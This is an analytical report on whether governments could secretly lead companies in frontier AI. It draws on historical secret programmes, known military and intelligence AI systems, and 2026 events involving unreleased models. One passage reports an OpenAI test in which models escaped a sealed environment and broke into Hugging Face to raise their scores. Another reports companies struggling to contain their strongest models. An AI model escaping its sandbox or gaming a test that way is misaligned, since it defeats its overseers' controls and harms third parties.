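The mathematics behind stealth aircraft was public. In 1962 the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev published a method for calculating how the edges of an object scatter radio waves. An American translation reached Denys Overholser, a Lockheed engineer, who used the method in a computer program for predicting an aircraft's radar reflection. Lockheed's lead was in turning the theory into an aircraft that could fly. Outsiders also knew roughly what the government was doing years before they knew the details.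 The secretary of defense announced in 1980 that the United States had stealth technology, and an F-117 crashed in California in 1986. That year a toy company sold a model of a "stealth fighter" with entirely the wrong shape. Outsiders would probably learn about a large secret AI programme in the same gradual way.

### The Manhattan Project

The American project to build an atomic bomb is the best evidence that a government can hide a huge programme from its own public. It cost about $2 billion and employed about 125,000 people at its peak. Full-scale work began in late 1942. *Solzhenitsyn and the Smyth Report* (Wellerstein, 2016) recounts that by the summer of 1945 the project had two industrial methods of enriching uranium, three industrial-sized reactors and three bombs. In its most expensive year it took about 0.4% of US economic output. The same share of 2024 output would be nearly $120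 billion, well above the government's current annual request for the whole national intelligence programme.

Wartime conditions made this secrecy possible. Officials asked newspapers not to write about atomic energy, most workers did not know what they were making, and even Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945. There were still leaks. In March 1944, for example, the Cleveland Press described a mysterious government city in New Mexico and named J. Robert Oppenheimer as its head, though few readers could have guessed what he was building. A similar project today would also have to avoid being exposed by satellite photographs, online permits and social media.

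The project failed to keep its secret from the Soviet Union. A British report explaining that a bomb was feasible reached Moscow through a spy in October 1941, according to the historian David Holloway (*David Holloway's Interview*, National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018). The physicist Klaus Fuchs later passed on information from inside Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs. In October 1944, the Soviet state security chief wrote that in 1942–43 his agents had obtained "important data" about the start of the American work (*Letter from Boris Merkulov to Lavrenty Beria*, 1944). The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, four years after the American one.

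The lead was short partly because of spying and partly because, as Holloway points out, physicists in several countries were pursuing the same ideas. In 1941 two Soviet physicists calculated, without any stolen documents, that a bomb would need only about 10 kilograms of the right kind of uranium. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, hoped to control the raw material. In December 1945 he claimed that the United States had about 90% of the world's uranium and thorium. But the Soviet Union found large deposits in its part of Germany, and by 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on its bomb programme, a third of them mining uranium in Eastern Europe.

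### What Flyorov learned from silence

In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving as an air force officer, noticed that articles on foreign uranium research had stopped appearing in scientific journals. He had helped discover that uranium atoms sometimes split on their own, and he was trying to follow the field in his spare time. Such articles had appeared regularly before the war, according to *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*, an encyclopedia entry. Flyorov concluded that the research had become secret because it had military uses, and that other countries were working on a bomb.

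His conclusion was right, although the scientists themselves had begun the silence. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes how the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard tried in early 1939 to persuade colleagues to withhold their results from Nazi Germany. The attempt failed that spring because Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris went on publishing. More than a year later, physicists outside the dictatorships had almost completely stopped publishing such results. By then they had important findings to hide, because in the spring of 1940 researchers in America had realised that a reactor could make plutonium, and two physicists in Britain had calculated that separating enough uranium-235 for a bomb was feasible.

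Flyorov's inference depended on knowing how many fission papers to expect. Suppose, for illustration, that journals would normally have published five over some period, each appearing independently. The chance of seeing none would be e^−5, or about 0.7%. If physicists had agreed to keep quiet, the chance might be 90%. Seeing none would then multiply the odds of secrecy by 0.90 ÷ 0.007, or about 130.

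The war could also explain the silence, because it might have sent the same physicists to work on radar. If there was a 50% chance that other war work would have ended the papers anyway, the silence would not even double the odds of secrecy. The journals alone were not enough to tell which explanation was right. Secrecy was plausible because fission had an obvious military use and its leading experts had all stopped publishing.

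This reasoning is consistent with the earlier point that finding no trace of a secret AI programme is no reason to be more confident that one exists. Flyorov had seen an established stream of papers stop. Nobody has ever seen a stream of papers from a government frontier AI programme, so there is no similar stop to notice.

Flyorov wrote to Igor Kurchatov, a leading Soviet nuclear physicist, and to Stalin. It is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*. The claim in Linda Hall Library's *Georgy Flyorov* (2026) that Stalin promptly set up a bomb programme in response is therefore doubtful. In Holloway's account, Stalin ordered a study of the bomb in September 1942 after receiving intelligence about German work, and the project stayed small until the bombing of Hiroshima. The British report had been in Moscow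 for almost a year by September 1942, but Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police, had suspected a trap, and the government was busy trying to stop the German army.

### Where companies overtook the state

Computing began with a secret government lead. British codebreakers were using an electronic computer, Colossus, in early 1944, two years before the US Army showed ENIAC to the public. Britain kept Colossus secret until the 1970s. By then the lead was long gone, because companies had been selling computers since the early 1950s and sales of each generation had paid for the next. The NSA commissioned some special machines, such as IBM's Harvest in 1962, but it also bought commercial supercomputers.

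Microchips followed the same pattern, although the government was essential to the industry at first. Engineers at two companies, Texas Instruments and Fairchild, invented the integrated circuit in 1958–59. In 1962 the US military and space programmes bought nearly all those made by American firms, largely for missiles and for the computer that guided Apollo spacecraft to the Moon. These orders helped the makers cut prices, which brought in other buyers, and by 1968 the military share had dropped to about 37%. The NSA later built its own chip factory at its Maryland headquarters but could not keep up with commercial technology at a reasonable cost, and in 2004 the Department of Defense turned to IBM for secure chips.

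By the 1980s defence officials worried more about losing American chip companies than about staying ahead of them. *The Global Research and Development Landscape* (Sargent and Gallo, 2021) puts Japanese firms' share of the world market for the main type of memory chip at more than 80% in 1986. The Department of Defense, which now depended on the chip industry but no longer led it, set up a research consortium, SEMATECH, with 11 companies. The government had contributed about $870 million to it by 1996, and analysts still disagree about whether it helped.

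The same shift happened across American research:

| | Early 1960s | Latest figures |
|---|---|---|
| Federal share of US research and development (R&D) spending | 67% (1964) | 19% (2024) |
| Business share of US R&D spending | 33% (1960) | 75% (2024) |
| Federal R&D spending as a share of GDP | 1.86% (1964) | 0.63% (2024) |
| US defence R&D as a share of the world's R&D | 36% (1960) | 3.1% (2019) |

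The 2024 figures come from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023* (2026), and the figures for defence and for business in 1960 come from Sargent and Gallo. After inflation, federal research spending more than doubled between 1960 and 2019, while business spending grew more than fifteenfold. In 2015 Michael Dumont, a senior defence official, said that the government "no longer has the leading edge" in developing its own capabilities, particularly in information technology.

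However, the government can fall behind business in total research spending and still lead in any field where it is the only serious spender. For example, the F-117 stealth aircraft entered service in 1983, in the decade when business research spending passed the government's.

### When secret work led, and whether AI fits

The successful cases have three conditions in common, though not every case meets all of them:

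| Case | Lead | Outside competitors | People and inputs | Commercial market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key cryptography | 2–6 years | Very few | Three mathematicians | Hardly any yet |
| Differential cryptanalysis | About 16 years | Very few | A small team | For ciphers, not for attacks on them |
| Spy satellites | Over 30 years | The Soviet Union | State-controlled rockets | Restricted by the state |
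| Stealth aircraft | Over 30 years | Few | A state-funded contractor | None |
| Atomic bomb | 4 years | A few governments | Huge inputs under wartime control | None |
| Frontier AI | Unknown | Several large companies | Large teams, mostly company-owned chips | Very large |

A secret lead ends when someone else makes the same discovery, so it tends to be shorter when more groups are looking. If each outside group has a 5% chance per year of making the discovery, the secret lasts 20 years on average with one group. With 20 independent groups, the chance that at least one succeeds in a given year is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%, and the average falls to about a year and a half. In the early 1970s, hardly anyone outside government and IBM studied ciphers seriously. Thousands of people now look for better ways to train AI models. They are not independent, since they read the same papers and change employers,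 but a secret method would still probably not stay exclusive for 16 years. It might stay exclusive for one or two, which is a long time in AI.

Frontier AI does not fit the second condition well either. Cocks needed no equipment, and a government researcher could have an equally good idea about training AI models. But Cocks could check his idea with simple arithmetic, whereas an AI researcher has to run experiments, and a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. Groves also needed vast resources, but his wartime government could direct scarce materials and labour to him. The US government does not currently have that kind of control over AI chips, since companies own most of them.

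The clearest difference between stealth and frontier AI is the market. Only governments wanted to buy stealth bombers, so companies had no reason to develop them with their own money. Frontier AI looks much more like microchips in this respect. Customers and investors pay for ever larger training runs, just as computer buyers once paid for better chips.

By contrast, a specialised military model, such as one that recognises submarines by their sound, could meet all three conditions. Few outsiders study the problem, the navy holds the recordings, and there is almost no civilian market. The historical cases therefore make a government lead in specialised models quite believable, but a lead in general-purpose AI much less so.

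### What these cases cannot show

People remember GCHQ's work and the F-117 because they succeeded and later became public. Many other secret programmes failed. The Navy spent billions of dollars on a secret stealth attack aircraft, the A-12, which the Department of Defense cancelled in 1991 before it had flown. For about two decades, American intelligence agencies also paid people who claimed to see distant places with their minds, until a 1995 review for the CIA found that this had never produced useful intelligence. Other failures presumably remain secret, so the famous successes don't show how often classified work beats public science. If five out of ten secret programmes had done so, secrecy would be a good sign of a lead, but if only five out of 500 had, it would be almost no sign at all.

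The known cases also exclude successes that are still secret, and including them would make the government's record look better. GCHQ waited 24 years to reveal Cocks's work, IBM's designers took about 20 years to explain DES, and CORONA's pictures stayed classified for 35 years. With similar delays, much of what agencies have discovered since 2000 would still be secret, so the public record is thinnest for the period in which modern AI developed.

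The three conditions have a similar weakness, because they come from the same few cases they are supposed to explain. A proper test would list secret programmes before their outcomes were known, then compare those that met the conditions with those that did not. Only people with access to the classified files could do that.

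## Government-built AI systems that have become known, and what officials say

Nobody outside government can list its secret AI programmes, but declassified papers, official announcements and leaks have revealed a few systems that governments built for themselves. None of these is known to be a general-purpose model that outperformed the companies' best. The two most secret, an American system for steering spy satellites and an Israeli language model, were specialised tools that depended on data no company could get. The American government's chatbots ran on companies' models.

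### A system for steering spy satellites

The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which runs America's spy satellites, developed the core of a system called Sentient between about 2010 and 2016. Sentient automates much of the work of deciding where to point satellites, each of which can watch only a small part of the Earth at a time. The NRO's *Sentient Program* (2019), a two-page document that the agency released with parts blacked out, describes the main steps.

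Staff first identify the observable signs of the activity they care about and the sensors that could detect them. The software then combines data from many sensors to recognise what is happening and predict what will happen next. It uses the predictions to choose what the satellites should collect, and it alerts the people who need the results. As a hypothetical example, if an intercepted radio signal suggested that a missile launcher had left its base, Sentient might direct another satellite to photograph the nearby roads.

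The description does not specify the underlying model, but Sentient did not begin as anything like a chatbot, since Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and its rivals, only in 2017. Companies had no real equivalent of Sentient because they had no comparable satellites, although the system reportedly uses commercial satellite images as well. It was therefore probably ahead of anything on sale, which makes it a good example of a narrow lead. Its reported budget in 2015–17 was only $238 million, about 2% of the estimated cost of building a site for a 2026 frontier training run.

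NRO leaders talked about Sentient at conferences from 2013 and briefed congressional committees on it, but kept the technical details secret. A marking on the released description shows that the agency had meant to keep it classified until January 2067.

The NRO is now adding language models. In *Leveraging AI to Develop and Operate The World's Best Space-Based ISR Capabilities*, the NRO's director, Scolese (2026), said that the agency was introducing AI agents that would turn plain-language questions into instructions for its systems, but he did not say whose models they used. He said the agency was doubling the number of AI chips in one of its computing facilities, but he did not give the number, so the facility's scale is unclear. He also called it "a major concern" that nobody can yet fully explain how such models reach their predictions. His speech gives no sign that the NRO had language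 models before the companies did.

### An Arabic model trained on intercepted calls

Israel's Unit 8200, an electronic-intelligence unit similar to the NSA, built its own language model partly because it could not get what it wanted from a company. The Israeli army set up a team to explore military uses after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. OpenAI refused to give Unit 8200 direct access to its model or let the unit install it on an offline network, according to +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, a joint investigation with Local Call and the Guardian. Another reason was that existing models understood the formal Arabic of books and news but not the spoken dialects the unit listens to.

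The unit had an enormous collection of spoken Arabic. One source told the investigation that the unit had trained the model on 100 billion words, which came partly from mass surveillance of Palestinians in the occupied territories. Even a call asking someone to come outside was useful, because transcripts of everyday speech are rare online. Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch objected that the army was using the private conversations of people not suspected of any crime to build a tool that might later cast suspicion on them. The unit already used smaller language models to search intercepted conversations, and sources said these had led to many more arrests.

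The team made little progress until the war in Gaza began in October 2023. Reservists who worked on language models at companies such as Google, Meta and Microsoft then joined the unit. One security source said their knowledge had previously been available only to "a very exclusive group of companies worldwide". This supports the earlier argument that a secret programme would have to get its experts from industry. It also shows that a country with conscription can get these experts quickly in wartime, without matching their company salaries.

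The amount of data gives a rough idea of the model's scale. Developers often estimate training compute by allowing six operations for each weight and each token, where a token is a word or part of a word. The model's real size is unknown, but suppose that it has 70 billion weights and that the 100 billion words make 250 billion tokens. Then:

Training compute = 6 × 70 billion × 250 billion ≈ 10^23 FLOP

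Training Grok 4 took about 5,000 times as much computing. At the speed assumed earlier, about 15 H100 chips could train the example model in 100 days. Meta said it had trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens, or 60 times as many as in this example. Unit 8200 may also have started from a model someone else had trained, since no report names a base model or rules one out.

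Nobody has published a comparison between the Israeli model and commercial ones. It may well have been better at Palestinian dialects but worse at almost everything else. The army later bought access to OpenAI's models as well, through Microsoft's Azure cloud service.

The project soon became known when Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, an intelligence officer who introduced himself as its leader, described it at a conference in Tel Aviv in 2024. Three security sources later confirmed it to the journalists, who could not establish whether the army had started using the model.

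### Chatbots that run on companies' models

The CIA has a tool called Osiris, which +972 Magazine compares to ChatGPT. Analysts use it to search and summarise open-source information, such as news reports. It had thousands of users across the American intelligence agencies by May 2024. Nand Mulchandani, then the CIA's chief technology officer, told the Associated Press that it ran on several companies' models, which he would not name. He also declined to say whether the agency was using generative AI for anything major on classified networks.

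The Air Force's chatbot, NIPRGPT, had a similar design. It is named after NIPRNet, the Department of Defense's main unclassified network. The Air Force launched it in June 2024 as an "experimental bridge" while it looked at companies' products, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Department of the Air Force launches NIPRGPT*. Users could upload their own documents and ask questions about them, but the rules in the Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT Cybersecurity FAQ* (2025) prohibited them from entering classified information, personal data or export-controlled material.

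The Air Force built the interface and security controls for NIPRGPT, but the models were customised versions of publicly available ones. They included Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT*. About 700,000 people across the department used the chatbot, but some AI companies complained that the Air Force was wasting time and money on something they already sold.

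The Army blocked NIPRGPT from its networks in April 2025. Gabriel Chiulli, the official who made the decision, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that he wanted clearer rules for Army data and better record-keeping. He also doubted that the Air Force would keep paying for a service that was free to use. The Army switched to Ask Sage, a private company's product that gives access to several commercial models. The Air Force closed NIPRGPT at the end of 2025, three weeks after the department launched GenAI.mil, a chatbot for all its staff that at first offered only Gemini.

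| System | Purpose | Underlying model | Compared with commercial products | How outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentient | Steering satellites and combining their data | None disclosed | Probably ahead in its own field | Officials' speeches and declassified papers |
| Unit 8200's model | Answering questions about intercepted Arabic | None disclosed | Possibly better at dialects, much less training data | A lecture and leaks |
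| Osiris | Summarising open-source information | Several companies' models | Similar, since it used them | Official statements |
| NIPRGPT | Office work on an unclassified network | Customised public models | Similar, since it used them | Official announcement |

These four systems are a small and biased sample. Officials could talk freely about Osiris and NIPRGPT because they handled unclassified material, but a government would be very unlikely to announce a secret general model. The declassified description of Sentient dates from before the boom in language models, and most classified systems built since then are probably still secret. The four systems show what governments have built when companies' products did not fit, but they do not rule out the existence of others.

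### What the Chinese military buys

Companies seem to lead in China too, although the Chinese government has more power over companies than the American government does and might be expected to run its own frontier programme. McFaul and Bresnick write in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* that, "to our knowledge", China's leading commercial laboratories and not its government develop the country's most capable models. They work at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, and have studied thousands of documents in which the People's Liberation Army (PLA) asks for AI products.

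The documents include requests for models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek. In August 2025, one unit wanted a DeepSeek system that could translate, analyse flight paths and compare images. Another request was for a DeepSeek-based system to control a group of unmanned vehicles. In May 2025, a military laboratory asked for 16 Nvidia H100 chips to use with the models DeepSeek-70B and Qwen-32B. Sixteen chips are enough to run or adapt such models, but the frontier training run in the earlier example needs 366,000. The best-known 70B DeepSeek model is a version of Meta's Llama, so the laboratory may have been planning to use an American company's work.

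*DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) found dozens of military procurement documents from a six-month period for tools based on DeepSeek's models. Private companies won most of the contracts. Dozens is a small number for a website that posts about 25,000 notices a day, and Reuters could not verify all the documents (Taipei Times, 2025). Still, the paper also cites military researchers who tested the models and found problems. DeepSeek's R1 model was too large for small drones, and the smaller version they considered sometimes assigned targets too aggressively.

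Chinese defence organisations build specialised models. In December 2024 a state-owned defence research institute applied to patent a method for training a language model for intelligence work. The training data would include agents' reports, intercepted signals and satellite data, according to Recorded Future (2025), a security company. DataExa, a private firm, launched a military model called Tianji in 2023 for tasks such as planning missions and allocating forces. *An Analysis of China's First Military LLM*, a blog post by chinatechnosphere, lists versions with 7, 14, 72 and more than 130 billion weights. The three smaller sizes match those of Alibaba's open Qwen models, which suggests that DataExa may have adapted Qwen. About six Huawei chips can run the 130-billion version. Like Unit 8200's work, these projects appear to combine modest models with unusual data.

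Chinese leaders call their policy of drawing on civilian technology "military-civil fusion". President Hu Jintao introduced it in 2007, and Xi Jinping made it a central part of his defence policy. Procurement records show that the government lowers barriers for civilian firms, and the firms bid for military contracts. The army does not automatically get whatever Chinese companies invent, though outsiders sometimes take the term to mean that.

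*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) has the best figures, drawn from 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. Of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts, nearly three-quarters were companies that reported no state ownership. These companies won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned firms or research institutions. But 11 of the 15 biggest winners were state-owned firms or research institutions with defence ties. McFaul and colleagues could not tell whether military-civil fusion had caused the newer companies' success.

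These records are much weaker evidence about secret work. The 2,090 contracts with published values totalled $535.5 million, or about $256,000 each on average, and also covered drones, robots and virtual-reality equipment, so they did not fund a frontier training run. But the data included no classified contracts, and a military laboratory that trained its own model would not need to publish a request for one. The requests for DeepSeek therefore show that the PLA uses commercial models, but not that it lacks better ones. Chinese law also requires companies to help with intelligence work, so a company could hand over a stronger unreleased model without any public contract.

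Many of the models the PLA asks for have published weights, so military engineers can run them offline and the developer cannot switch them off. That solves some of the problems Israel had with OpenAI and the United States has had with Anthropic, but every other country's armed forces can download the same files.

### What American officials say

American officials mostly describe the government as a customer trying to catch up. Trump's June 2026 memorandum on AI and national security gave agencies 120 days to change how they buy AI, to close "the capability gap" between what the public can use and what national security staff can use. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) reads this as a "tacit admission" that secrecy rules and slow procurement had left the armed forces behind.

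The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) makes adapting commercial or open-source models the normal approach. Agencies may develop their own AI where "security or mission limitations" make a commercial product unsuitable. This exception would cover tools like Sentient and could cover a frontier model. The memorandum also includes a plan for secure AI computing facilities and a reserve of outside experts the government could call on. These measures, like the memorandum's contract rules, make most sense for a government that does not have enough computing power, staff or control over its suppliers.

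The same view was common before the memorandum. The Department of Defense's AI office, CDAO, described its policy as a "commercial-first approach" when it awarded contracts to frontier AI companies in 2025. In March that year Ben Buchanan, formerly President Biden's special adviser on AI, told the New York Times podcaster Ezra Klein that AI was the first revolutionary technology in about a century that the department had not funded. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts* (Bowne, 2023), a thesis by a military lawyer, also describes AI as a technology that industry mostly funds and develops, unlike earlier military technologies. Buchanan's claim is fair for the frontier models of the 2020s but too strong for AI as a whole, since the department paid for much of the early academic research from the 1960s onwards.

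In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* (Nguyen and Horowitz), Vinh Nguyen, a former chief data scientist for operations at the NSA, writes that the United States is among the biggest customers for a technology it "cannot replicate" and cannot easily give up. But he also says that the national security community has lost control of the core technology "even where it remains ahead", without saying where that is. The phrase fits a narrow lead in a few intelligence tasks better than a lead in general models, which he says the government cannot outbuild.

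By March 2026, the Department of Defense had decided to stop using Anthropic's Claude, which until recently had been the only large language model publicly known to run on its classified networks, according to Scientific American. The department was working to "develop alternatives", according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026), and its AI chief, Cameron Stanley, described efforts to install a different existing model. In Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO 'pretty confident' about life after Anthropic* (2026), Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, named OpenAI's model and Google's Gemini as replacements. He also admitted that relying on "one primary provider" had been a problem. The search for replacements also suggests that the department had no better model of its own that it could use widely, since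 this would have been an obvious time to introduce one.

### How far to trust these statements

Officials who admit that the government is behind are somewhat credible, because people usually hide weaknesses. But the admission can also help to justify bigger budgets and faster purchasing, and the June memorandum blames previous administrations for the problem. Michael had a different motive when he said that replacing Claude would cause little disruption, because the department was fighting Anthropic in court at the time.

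Many officials would also not know about a secret frontier programme if it were a special access programme. Even Stanley and Michael, who were senior enough to know about a lot of classified work, might not have been on its access list. Buchanan may have had wider access at the White House, but he had left by the time he spoke. An official who did know might have to protect the programme with a cover story, as officials did with the CORONA satellites.

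The memorandum compares the public with the whole "national security workforce", which is huge. If 200 of its members had a secret model better than anything on sale, the rest would still have worse AI than the public, and the memorandum would still be accurate. It is therefore much better evidence that most staff lack the best AI than that no small group has it.

By a rough calculation, such statements should only slightly change anyone's mind about whether a very secret programme exists. Suppose there was a 90% chance that officials would talk like this if no programme existed, and a 70% chance if one did, because most of them would not know about it and the others would keep quiet. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance that the programme existed should then lower that to about 8%. Nguyen's statement deserves more weight than most, because he worked inside the NSA and could have avoided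 the subject if he had wanted to protect a secret model.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported in 2022 that the Department of Defense's first inventory of AI projects listed 685 but left out classified ones. In 2023 the office found that the department had no department-wide guidance on buying AI. The 2023 finding supports what officials say about slow adoption, but neither finding shows whether classified programmes have more capable AI than companies do.

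The June memorandum also called for a classified annex within 90 days, by early September 2026. The annex could mention a government-built frontier model, but it could equally cover cyberattacks, intelligence about China's AI or the terms of secret contracts. Biden's 2024 memorandum on the same subject also had a classified annex, and Michael Horowitz, a former Department of Defense official who assessed the new memorandum alongside Nguyen, sees more continuity than change between the two policies. An annex is therefore normal in such a document and not a sign of a hidden model.

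## What companies' unreleased models have done in tests and in cryptography

By late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models that were stronger than anything they sold, so a secret government programme would have to beat those models to have the lead. That year the companies' models worked on the security of the US government's classified networks and on cryptography, two subjects the government knows unusually well. Nobody has published a direct comparison between a company's model and a government's, and these two cases are the closest thing to one.

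### How far ahead the unreleased models are

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is the best-documented example of an unreleased model. Outsiders learned of it in late March 2026, when Anthropic accidentally exposed a draft blog post about it. About two weeks later Anthropic announced the model but did not put it on sale, because criminals could have used it to attack software. Anthropic instead gave early access to more than 40 large technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, through Project Glasswing, so they could fix their products first. The project later grew to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

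Mythos Preview was much better at programming than Anthropic's public models. On SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models repair real software bugs, it solved 93.9% of the problems, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. Claude Opus 4.6, which had held the record since February, solved 80.8%. Mythos Preview also found thousands of serious weaknesses in widely used software, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system built for security. Intelligence agencies have long collected weaknesses that a program's makers do not know about. The journalist Kelsey Piper pointed out that a private company now had them for almost every well-known piece of software.

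In early June Anthropic released Fable 5, a limited version of Mythos, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. The public therefore waited more than two months after the leak for a comparable model, and even then Anthropic held back the full version. Anthropic's lead over the public was longer than that, because it must have been testing Mythos for some time before the leak. The 30 days of early access in Trump's order would cover less than half of such a delay.

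OpenAI revealed an unreleased model of its own in July 2026, after an internal test of hacking skills went wrong. The test was meant to run in a sealed environment, but OpenAI's models found a way onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to get data that would raise their scores. Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* quotes OpenAI's description of the models, which included GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable prerelease model". OpenAI had lowered the models' refusal rates for the test, so its researchers were using models that were less restricted than the public versions and, in one case, more capable. The company did not report what each model had contributed, so the incident shows that the unreleased model was ahead of the public ones but not by how much.

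Mathematical results are better evidence of what unreleased models can do, because outsiders can check a proof without seeing the model that wrote it. In July Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that halved the effective key strength of HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures that experts had been examining for two years. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. In early November a startup called Physical Superintelligence used a non-public Anthropic model to prove the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of quantum computers. Its system found the proof on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers reporting results from unreleased Claude models on lattice cryptography, a family of newer encryption methods.

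These results don't measure the gap either, since nobody has reported whether a public model could have done the same with as much time and money. But the startup's proof shows that Anthropic let at least one small company use a model that the public could not, so early access wasn't limited to governments.

| Model | In internal use by | Public release |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Late March 2026 | A limited version of Mythos, Fable 5, in early June 2026 |
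| OpenAI's unnamed prerelease model | July 2026 | Unknown |
| Claude models behind the lattice papers | November 2026 | None by 30 November 2026 |

METR, an independent evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated in November 2026 that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. At that rate, a two-month delay would give a company as large a lead as a four-month delay did before. The published assessment omits most of the evidence METR found most informative, which Anthropic redacted to avoid helping other developers.

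On 24 November Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both held models far more powerful than their public ones, and that the companies had struggled to contain or control them in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed that the strongest models could be released safely. "Far more powerful" is not a measurement, and people who work on a technology may overrate it. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If the companies did that, the public might never get the best models, rather than getting them a few months late.

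Some experts think the gap is smaller than this suggests. In June more than 100 cybersecurity specialists and executives asked the government to lift its restrictions on Anthropic. They wrote that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Their request gave them a reason to play down the danger, but many of them also regularly used other models for the same work. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief, guessed in April that models with freely downloadable weights would catch up at finding bugs in about six months. The best rough estimate for 2026 is that a leading company's unreleased models were at least two months ahead of its products and perhaps six months ahead of anything an army could download.

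### The test on classified networks

Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a Senate hearing on 11 June 2026 that Mythos "broke into almost all" of the government's classified systems when the government tried it on its own networks. He said this took hours, not weeks, and cited General Joshua Rudd, who runs both the NSA and Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare organisation. No government agency had publicly confirmed the claim when IBTimes UK published *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours*.

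Other officials soon gave a milder account. On 23 June one told the Associated Press that Mythos had found weaknesses in classified systems within hours but had not necessarily exploited them. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports that another official told the defence editor of The Economist that Warner had misunderstood Rudd, and that the work was red-teaming, in which authorised testers attack a network so that its owners can fix it.

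Red teams often break in, so the two accounts don't conflict on that point. The larger disagreement is about whether Mythos only found flaws or also used them. A flaw may be useless to an attacker who cannot reach it, or another safeguard may block the attack. Intruders also often need several flaws in a row. If an attack needed three and each worked half the time, it would succeed only one time in eight. The official's version is therefore much less alarming than Warner's, though it would still be a remarkable result for a few hours' work.

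Neither account is detailed enough for a proper comparison with human experts. Warner mentioned weeks, which suggests that human testers normally need that long, but he did not explain it. Nobody has published which systems Mythos attacked, how serious the flaws were, or whether the testers had given it passwords or a starting point inside the network. Operators may repair software slowly on networks cut off from the internet. If so, the result could reflect old software as much as Mythos's ability, and the specialists who thought that other models were nearly as good might have expected those models to do well too.

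The test is still some evidence against a secret government model. The NSA sets the security rules for these networks and has good reason to want them safe. If it had already had a model as good as Mythos at finding flaws, it would probably have found many of these weaknesses and had them repaired. But the few people allowed to use a secret model might have been reserving it for attacks on foreign networks. The owners of the American networks might also have known about some of the flaws and not yet fixed them.

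The NSA's red teams had access to Mythos through Project Glasswing, the scheme that also served Apple and Cisco, but had since lost it, according to the official who spoke to The Economist's editor. Some NSA analysts also lost access to the newer Mythos 5 after the administration restricted its export. If the official was right, these teams had neither a special version of Mythos nor a secret substitute that made it unnecessary. However, one of Defense One's sources said the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under "prior arrangements". No details of those arrangements are public, and they could have given other parts of the NSA better access.

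Before announcing Mythos publicly in April, Anthropic briefed senior US officials on what the model could do in attack and defence. They included staff of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect the country's computer systems. Anthropic also offered to help the government evaluate the model, although Platformer could not establish whether officials were accepting. Anthropic built the model and then told the government about it, as one would expect if companies lead.

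### The warnings of 2 December 2026

Cryptography is a better test of the government's abilities, because the NSA has for decades hired mathematicians to break codes. Most internet security depends on public-key cryptography, either RSA or a newer kind that uses elliptic curves. Elliptic-curve cryptography relies on a different mathematical problem and needs much shorter keys for the same security, with a 256-bit key about as strong as a 3,072-bit RSA key. A large enough quantum computer could break both, so the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has approved replacements known as post-quantum cryptography.

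On 2 December 2026 the NSA announced that frontier AI companies had told the government about recent discoveries that affected the security of some cryptography in use. It said these discoveries, together with existing concerns about quantum computers, posed a "significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. It told operators of military and intelligence networks to speed up their move to new cryptographic methods immediately, and said they should isolate and monitor any system they could not fix at once, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*.

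The same day the NSA joined CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy for the White House, in a calmer statement. The three agencies confirmed the companies' discoveries and said that they had assessed them together with the companies. They concluded that the advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography concerned. They still wanted industry to upgrade faster, because they expected criminals and foreign adversaries to have similar AI before long, as The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* explains. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI in general.)

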